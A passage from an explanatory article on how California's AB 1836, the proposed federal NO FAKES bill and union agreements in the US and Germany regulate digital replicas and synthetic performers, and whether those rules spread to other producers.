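The third condition means the law mainly helps performers outside the union agreement. Suppose a non-union actor signs a contract that gives a producer the right to use their likeness "in any project, by any means, forever". The producer can't rely on that clause to have a replica play the actor's scenes. A clause can be enforced if the contract describes the scenes clearly. The law sets no minimum fee and doesn't stop a producer from rejecting an actor who won't sign.

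The second law, AB 1836, requires consent to use digital replicas of dead performers in films and sound recordings. The California legislature passed it in August 2024 with SAG-AFTRA's support. The performer's heirs, or whoever holds the rights, can claim at least $10,000 if a company uses a replica without permission. The law has exceptions for satire, criticism and some historical and biographical works, much like those in the union contract. It protects only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, which may exclude most background actors.

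Other states have different rules, and some have hardly any. The federal NO FAKES bill, which the union supports, would apply across the country. It would give people rights over their own voice and likeness and require online platforms to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. A living person could license the right for no more than ten years at a time, but this limit would not apply where a union contract covers digital replicas.

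The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

All three measures protect only identifiable people, so none would give anyone a claim over the synthetic shopkeeper. They would extend the union's rules on replicas to companies outside the agreement, but not its rules on synthetic performers.

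### Whether other companies will follow

Equity expects the American agreement to set a standard for the whole industry. The opposite view is that strict rules will mostly move AI work to companies they don't cover. Crabtree-Ireland used a version of that argument against a complete ban.

There is good evidence that replica rules spread. The German agreement contains the main elements of Hollywood's 2023 deal, and Stuetzle and Bischoff conclude that Hollywood has so far led in shaping an international standard. A lawyer who negotiated for the German producers wrote in *KI-Ausblick* that the American unions' rules were increasingly appearing in contracts in Germany. Netflix's German terms repeat much of the American list of post-production changes that need no consent. The phrase "reasonably specific description" appeared in SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract before California put it into law.

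Employers have their own reasons to copy these rules. A producer that wants to sell a film internationally needs to show that it had the right to use every face and voice in it. The Produktionsallianz presented its agreement as a way to gain legal certainty and avert an AI moratorium. Its chief executive said the industry was better off finding its own solutions than waiting for politicians.

The rules on synthetics have not spread in the same way. Hollywood producers had a duty to notify and bargain from 2023, but neither German document includes one. Of these agreements, only SAG-AFTRA's animation contract has adopted the 2026 AI improvements so far, and it is with the same employers. The talks between Equity and Pact will be a better test of whether the rules can spread, because Equity wants a commitment to favour human performances from producers who have never accepted the American commitment.

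There is also little evidence that AI work is moving to outside companies. These companies are making films and series with synthetic casts, such as *Misaligned* and the AI-generated micro-dramas, but that doesn't show that the agreement led them to do so. Particle6 introduced Norwood a year before the new test took effect, and no studio is known to have moved a production elsewhere to avoid the test.

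A major studio would find it hard to leave the agreement, because it needs union actors for most of its films. It could more easily let companies outside the agreement take the risk of making films with synthetic casts, then buy the ones that succeed. If streaming services bought many of these films, union members would lose work even if every company that signed the agreement obeyed it.
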